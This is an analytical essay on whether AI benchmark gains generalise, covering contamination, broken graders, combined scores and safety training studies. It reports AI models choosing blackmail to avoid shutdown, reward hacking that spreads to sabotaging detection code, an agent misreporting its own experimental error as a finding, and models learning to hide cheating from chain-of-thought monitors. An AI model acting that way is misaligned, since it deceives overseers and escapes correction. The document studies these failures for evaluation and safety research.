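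Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score supports a wider claim only with further assumptions, which need their own evidence. Predicting results on new items of the same kind requires fewer assumptions than predicting them on related tasks. They cite research, mostly on specialised prediction models, in which gains on one benchmark often did not carry over even within the same field.

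### Why benchmark scores rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI uses this tendency to combine 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) both have a difficulty of about 145, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, according to Epoch AI. A program finds the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best fit all the known scores, which allows it to compare models that took different tests.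 The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes its approach as the simplest statistical framework possible.

The tendency of benchmark scores to rise together is called a common factor, and it is evidence that benchmarks measure something they share. A model that had learned only one test's quirks would do well on that test and no better on the rest. But a common factor doesn't show that training for one benchmark improves scores on the others, because newer models are usually larger and have had more training of every kind, which could raise scores across benchmarks.

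In an invented example, a developer releases six models, a year apart. Each year it adds enough arithmetic training to raise the arithmetic score by 10 points, and enough translation training to raise the translation score by as much. Chance moves each score by about 3 points. Across the six models, the two scores will have a correlation of about 0.97, although the arithmetic training never improved translation. Developers who build training tasks for dozens of benchmarks at once could produce the same pattern.

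The index also uses only benchmark scores, so anything that most benchmarks share, such as clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade, becomes part of the common factor. A model could be good at such tasks and still struggle when nobody has defined the job.

A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed 164 to 167 on a version of the index for software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. It also cites an analysis in which Epoch found a second dimension in the scores and named it "Claudiness".

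*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 160 to 170.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is less like an ordinary benchmark. It contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, that freelancers completed for pay in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare each AI agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Within eight months Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

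This is strong evidence that recent progress extends to work people pay for. A model can't produce a floor plan and a set of photorealistic bathroom pictures by recalling the answer to a test question. The results also agree fairly well with the capabilities index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 (Epoch updates the index as new results arrive), and both completed about 21% of the freelance projects in Anthropic's table. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, a record at the time according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Under the index's formula, a rise from 21% to 41.3% over those 5 points would imply a slope of about 0.19, close to that of ARC-AGI. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, but the jump doesn't look strange.

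It is harder to say how much of the rise is spillover. Developers have been buying training tasks based on office work, so some of the progress probably came from practising similar jobs. Some may also have come from better tools, since the testers ran the newer models in programs such as Claude Code and added the ability to operate graphical software. Progress was also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems.

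The AI judges that the testers tried ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was still flawed. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it. AI agents are worst at this kind of work, so the 41.3% would mean much less if it came from an AI judge.

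Even a very high score would leave part of a freelancer's job untested. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on these projects to accompany real usefulness, but noted that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files.

### Epoch tests its own jobs

Epoch has also tried the models on its own work, which leaves more for them to work out. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning experiments and writing short research reports. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would have, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without help.

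Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. An employee who handed in work of this quality would have to redo it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into it that the point was lost. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding.

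The next round, in November, included newer versions of both models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on the capabilities index. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard in analysing a data centre.

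If the rounds are comparable, Fable gained about 17 points on Epoch's tasks while its index rose by 8, and Astra gained nothing while its index rose by about 5. Astra's index gains seem not to have carried over to these tasks, but the tasks may simply suit Claude models. With so few tasks, chance may also explain part of the gap. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap is then unlikely to be pure luck, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30.

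The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also less bleak than it sounds, because a test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always be made up of tasks they can't do yet. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Other people's tests of the same two models disagree with one another. The blogger thezvi collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra clearly led Fable 5.2 on GDPx, another test of professional tasks. But at Every, a company of 30 that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. The team called it a step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon when building software. Several people working on hard problems were impressed, though, and one said it had finished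 a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5.

A decline in writing quality would be consistent with substitution, but it could also come from a change of style that Every happened to dislike or a training mistake unrelated to benchmarks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

### What a controlled comparison needs

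Comparing released models, even many of them, can't settle how far gains reach beyond the benchmark. Models from different companies differ in size, training text, tools, human feedback and computing power, as well as in how hard their developers pushed for benchmark scores. Versions from one company also differ in many of these ways. Outsiders rarely know which tasks a model trained on, so they usually can't tell which model had more benchmark training.

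In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, including on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. This may well be spillover, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from programming practice, better vision, a larger model, or training on other robot tasks.

A proper test would start with three copies of one saved model. One copy trains on tasks like the benchmark, another gets the same amount of training on varied work, and the third gets no further training. All three then take the benchmark, a set of fresh tasks of the same kind, and a test of other work, marked by people who don't know which copy produced what. The table shows how to read the results for the benchmark-trained copy if its benchmark score rose.

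| Fresh tasks of the same kind | Other work | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the untrained copy | No better than the untrained copy | The benchmark has become a poor measure |
| Better | Better than the untrained copy | Spillover |
| Better | Level with both other copies | Missing spillover |
| Better | Level with the untrained copy, worse than the one trained on varied work | Missing spillover, and substitution of effort |
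| Better | Worse than the untrained copy | The training did damage |

Training a comparison copy of the model on varied work takes the most resources, and experimenters usually leave it out. Without it, they can tell whether benchmark training helps or harms other abilities, but not whether using the same computing power on varied work would have helped more. They would also have to repeat each training run several times, because runs with identical settings can produce different results.

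### Training on mathematics alone

Several experiments from 2025 have at least some of these controls. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first looked at more than 20 open models given further training for reasoning. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. On its own, this would suggest that mathematics is a narrow skill.

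The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics only. One copy learned by imitating worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The reinforcement-learning copy also did well outside mathematics, while the imitation copy often lost general abilities. So the subject of the training can't fully explain the narrow gains in the first comparison. Consistent with this, imitation changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training also damaged the models that Chen and colleagues trained on test answers.

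How far gains spread also seems to depend on what the model already knows. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning in six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training of their own. The first three are common in the text from which models first learn, so training in other fields may help a model use what it has already learned, but not where it has learned little.

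Training for correct answers can also damage a quality that nobody rewards. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could make models decline to answer over 80% less often, which made them more likely to invent answers to unanswerable questions. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up 10% of the training, the models recovered much of their caution and lost little accuracy on ordinary problems. This suggests that the original reward had taught the models always to answer. If limited capacity had forced a trade-off between caution and accuracy, restoring caution should have reduced accuracy more.

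### Fixing the test or fixing the conduct

Developers can also train towards a test of conduct, which is harder to measure than mathematics. In 2025 Anthropic described fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this kind of behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

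Researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it resisted the temptation. Then they prompted for responses that also included ethical reasoning, and kept only those in which the model behaved well. In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer without having to act.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
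|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows did equally well on the test. Anthropic also has an automated audit that looks for a much wider range of misconduct. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve audit results, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

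The dilemmas had been a useful warning sign because a model that failed them probably had wider problems. Training on lookalike dilemmas removed the failures but not the wider problems, so the gains didn't spill over and the test became a poor measure. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason, though they don't report that it damaged other conduct. The model trained to give advice did better on the audit with a tenth as much data, so a developer who trains on lookalikes is also substituting them for more useful training.

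The comparison has a weakness, because the advice data differed in more than its subject. Claude had also rewritten every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The rewriting therefore accounts for much of the gain on the dilemmas, and the experiment doesn't show how much the change of situation contributed to the better audit results. The team also tried many datasets while watching their scores on the dilemmas, so the lowest figures somewhat understate misbehaviour.

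Other training that looked nothing like the test also worked. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In another, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations about harmful requests made conduct in the dilemmas improve faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Most of Claude 4's safety training had been plain chat, and the model had apparently not learned to apply it when working as an agent.

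Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models documents describing different sets of intended values, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models came to hold different values, so the documents must have changed how the training generalised. A developer who knows only the training tasks therefore can't predict how far an improvement will reach.

### When a shortcut spreads

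Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used documents or instructions to teach a model about possible hacks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to hacking. One hack was to end the test program early with a success signal.

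At about the point when the model learned to reward hack, its results also worsened on tests of other misconduct, which it had not been trained to commit. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the job 12% of the time.

After ordinary safety training with chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Someone who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacks.

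One surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. It still hacked in more than 99% of attempts, but other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think the model had learned to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission weakened the association. The result is hard to explain by divided effort alone, because the tasks and the cheating were nearly the same, yet one added instruction prevented most of the other misconduct.

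The experiment shows that a bad grader can do damage well beyond the score it inflates. It can't show how common such spreading is, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and made sure the model knew the hacks. Giving the model permission to hack during training contains the damage but doesn't fix the grader, and the model still submits programs that pass their tests without doing the job.

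## Replacing, hiding and adding measures

A developer who distrusts a benchmark can optimize for it less, by weakening incentives, stopping earlier or giving less detailed feedback. The developer can also change the measure, by using new tasks, keeping tasks secret or scoring more qualities. Each of these changes addresses only some causes of the gap between gains in the score and gains in what it stands for.

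### New tasks

New tasks remove the advantage of having memorised old ones. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and others wrote new school arithmetic problems to match those in GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families. Some benchmarks now renew their tasks continually. LiveBench draws questions from recent sources, and others count only tasks newer than a model's training data.

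Replacing a test's questions with new ones of the same kind still rewards skill at that kind of question. Koretz and colleagues studied American pupils whose teachers had prepared them for a particular test. The pupils did about equally well on a second version of that test, but worse in mathematics on a different test. New tasks don't improve the grader either, and the grader was a large part of the trouble with SWE-bench Verified's successor.

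When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released the year before. Deng, Da and colleagues had tried to avoid several known faults (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They left out trivial changes, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines. People rewrote the task descriptions, added requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad. At first, there was less memorisation too. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

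The recommendation lasted five months. In April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. In June Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and explained why in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

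By then the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then reviewed them twice. In one review, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this way, so the true share may be higher.

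Some tests required details that the task did not mention, and some descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete work, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

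The engineers judged that a sound answer could fail on the remaining tasks, about 25% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 36 of these tasks. The score doesn't show whether it guessed well, followed the project's usual habits, remembered the fix or looked it up.

OpenAI traces the faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions that the task description leaves out. Deng and colleagues' extra requirements evidently did not make up for this. A replacement built from the same kind of material can have the same grading problems, even if models have not memorised any of its answers when it is released.

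### Comparing scores across tests

A new benchmark also makes progress harder to track. If a model scored 60% on last year's tasks and its successor scores 55% on this year's, the successor may be worse or the tasks may be harder. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index with the same model, GPT-5.5, and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. As The Decoder reports, GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, so one unusually low result had reduced its average.

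Testers can reconnect the record by running some old models on the new tasks, the kind of overlap that Epoch's index relies on.

Repairing a benchmark is an alternative to replacing it. Cruz and Aji describe GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version, so faulty questions had hidden a real difference between the models. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's audit to repair SWE-bench Pro because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

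DeepSWE is already becoming less useful for comparing the leading models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that four models are within 0.9 points of one another on the DeepSWE leaderboard, at about 72%. On the paper's new benchmark of 100 programming tasks, the same four are far apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32% and 34%. Tuning to DeepSWE may explain part of the near-tie there, since DeepSeek's model did worse when testers altered the tasks. But Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for leading models, and harder tasks can show differences in ability that easier ones miss.

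### Secret tasks

ExpertCrowd-SWE also keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Engineers wrote each change for the benchmark and did not publish it. During the test, the agent has no internet access and cannot read the reference solution, the grader or later versions of the project. These restrictions prevent the kind of copying that led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro.

For tasks that have to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. Canary strings are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find the material and remove it from training data, but they work only if developers filter for them.

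Private tasks can also help show whether a public score is inflated. Besides its public tasks, SWE-bench Pro has 858 held-out tasks and 276 from the private code of start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the start-up tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Memorisation could explain some of the difference, but so could harder code, the explanation Deng and colleagues give. The held-out tasks would make a fairer comparison because they resemble the public ones and come from other projects. The original paper reserves them for later checks and reports no scores on them.

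Hiding the tasks stops models from recalling the answers, but it doesn't make the grader check anything more. It can also keep a grader's faults from being found. Deng and colleagues described the same checks for all three sets, so the private tasks probably have faults like those OpenAI found in the public ones, but outsiders cannot look for them.

This problem applies fully to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the company disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them, and gave no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers manual reviews, unstated requirements in the tests and checks for leaks. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, he wants a separate score for that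 part.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji proposed in March 2026 to make the secrecy temporary, as in a mathematics olympiad. Organisers would publish the rules in advance, including the input format and time limits, but keep the tasks and even their types secret. They would also publish in advance a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files. Developers would hand over a finished model before the scoring, or commit to one version if they run it on their own servers. The organisers would run every model with the same software, then publish the tasks and the scoring code.

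The exam would address more causes of inflated scores than an ordinary private test. Developers could not practise the format or adjust their models to earlier scores on the same tasks. They could still build 50 versions and enter the best, but they would have to choose it using other tests, and luck on those tests would not carry over to the exam. Publishing everything afterwards would let outsiders check the grader, though only once the scores were known.

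Cruz and Aji had not run a pilot, and they list several weaknesses. With few tasks, the ranking may depend on which abilities the committee happened to include. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could change it during the exam without the organisers noticing. The plan also needs trustworthy organisers and people willing to write good tasks for an event with no reputation yet. Because each exam uses up its tasks, scores from consecutive years are as hard to compare as those from any other renewed benchmark, unless the organisers retest some old models.

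### Putting several scores together

Adding a measure gives developers a reason to care about a quality that the score left out. How much the new measure protects that quality depends on how the scores are combined. In this invented example, a developer compares four new versions with a model whose code is correct in 70% of cases and secure in 70%. In the last column, the developer averages the two scores but rejects any version that scores below 60% for security.

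| Version | Correct | Secure | Average | Geometric mean | Average with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A | 95 | 50 | 72.5 | 68.9 | rejected |
| B | 95 | 55 | 75 | 72.3 | rejected |
| C | 95 | 60 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 77.5 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 | 74.8 | 75 |

Under the average, versions A, B and C all score higher than the original because their gain in correctness outweighs their loss of security. Under the geometric mean, A scores lower than the original, but B and C still score higher. With correctness at 95%, the average stays above the original's 70 as long as security is above 45%, while the geometric mean requires about 52%. The floor rules out A and B, but above 60% it allows the same trade-offs as the average. All three rules put C first, although its code is less secure than the original's.

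A floor at the original's own 70% would leave D as the only acceptable new version. But strict floors also reject good models by chance. A model whose security has not changed has roughly even odds of scoring slightly below its true level on a new test, so it would pass ten independent floors of this kind about once in a thousand attempts. Floors therefore need a margin for error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner allowed one when they required their automated researchers' methods to preserve a model's general abilities.

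ExpertCrowd-SWE combines these ideas. Each patch's score is a weighted sum of its marks on separate criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a patch that fails one cannot score above a cap, for example 0.60. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and a patch that fails one scores zero.

A patch can make up for failing a blocker by scoring well on other criteria, but it can't make up for failing a gate. A patch that earns 0.90 on the criteria and fails a blocker still gets 0.60, which beats a patch that passes the blocker and earns 0.50. Making every criterion a gate would prevent this, but it would also hide differences between weaker models. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one clearly outscores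 the other three.

They also tested the graders, which helps prevent undeserved marks. Every grader had to give the author's solution full marks and unchanged code zero. On 30 tasks it also had to reject deliberate cheats, such as patches that edited the tests, and on 35 it had to accept a valid alternative solution. These checks cover only the cheats that somebody thought of. The criteria that need an AI judge cover the kind of points a maintainer would raise in a review, but they make up less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight, so a patch that is hard to read loses very few marks.

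### Expert reviewers

A person who reads the whole answer can notice faults that are not on a grading checklist. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

The time needed for human review adds up quickly. Vrdoljak and colleagues scored 3,495 attempts by seven models. If an engineer needed half an hour to review each patch, reviewing them all would take about 1,750 hours, or most of a working year. Reinforcement learning can involve far more attempts, so people can grade only a sample. Developers can train a reward model to imitate the reviewers, but strong selection will then favor attempts that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

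Reviewers are also inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers blamed weak tests more than twice as often as the AI agents did, and their judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the 74% may overstate agreement between independent reviewers.

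Cruz and Aji advise organisers to use human judging sparingly, to hide which model produced each answer, and to report how they measured agreement. Hiding the model's name prevents favouritism towards a company. But if most reviewers like long or attractive answers, they will still favour those answers, and a model trained on their grades will learn to produce them.

### The Gemini 4 Argon episode

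Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to search this text for signs of cheating. This works because models often mention a shortcut before they take it. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, this way, and that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and answers.

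An obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever the monitor finds something. In OpenAI's experiments, light training of this kind made models more capable and better behaved. But under stronger pressure the models learned to hide their intentions, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Google reported the same effect in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

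Features of solutions associated with hacking also became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The likely reason is that a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.3, while a shortcut always gets a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.8 for mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward for cheating openly to 0.2, which is below the honest average. But cheating silently still gets 1, however large the penalty is. About one in nine hacks in Google's run was silent from the start, so training could reinforce silent cheating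 even if the model had no intention to deceive.

The monitor had been useful because mentioning a shortcut and taking it usually happened together. Training against the mention weakened that connection, so this is a case of causal Goodhart. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden during training, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, although the affected run was small and not part of any released model. A penalty based on the submitted code would not have rewarded silence, but it could have rewarded shortcuts that the check missed.

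### Measures for observation only

In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It uses what they find to help repair training tasks that are vulnerable to shortcuts. A repaired task no longer rewards the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it, so the monitors can improve training without becoming part of the reward.

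One objection to keeping a measure out of training is that developers will still select on it. A team that discards every version its monitor flags is using the monitor to choose models. Suppose that out of 100 versions, 60 are sound, 30 cheat openly and 10 cheat silently. Discarding the 30 open cheats raises the share of sound versions from 60% to 86%. This selection helps, but the monitor can't detect the 10 cheating versions that remain.

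The damage builds up if the team then bases its next models only on training recipes that passed. Some recipes pass because they prevent cheating and others because they hide it, and both get the same result from the monitor. The objection is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but a few release decisions a year put much less pressure on a measure than thousands of training steps do. There may also be less direct pressure, which thezvi suggests as one possible reason why written reasoning is getting harder to monitor even though the developers avoid training on it.

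Anthropic's fictional dilemmas became a poor guide to Claude's wider behaviour once the model had trained on similar ones, though the broader audit still showed which training had worked better. An outside organisation could run such an audit and tell the developer only whether a model passed. But if customers began choosing models by the result, the developer would again have a reason to train for it.
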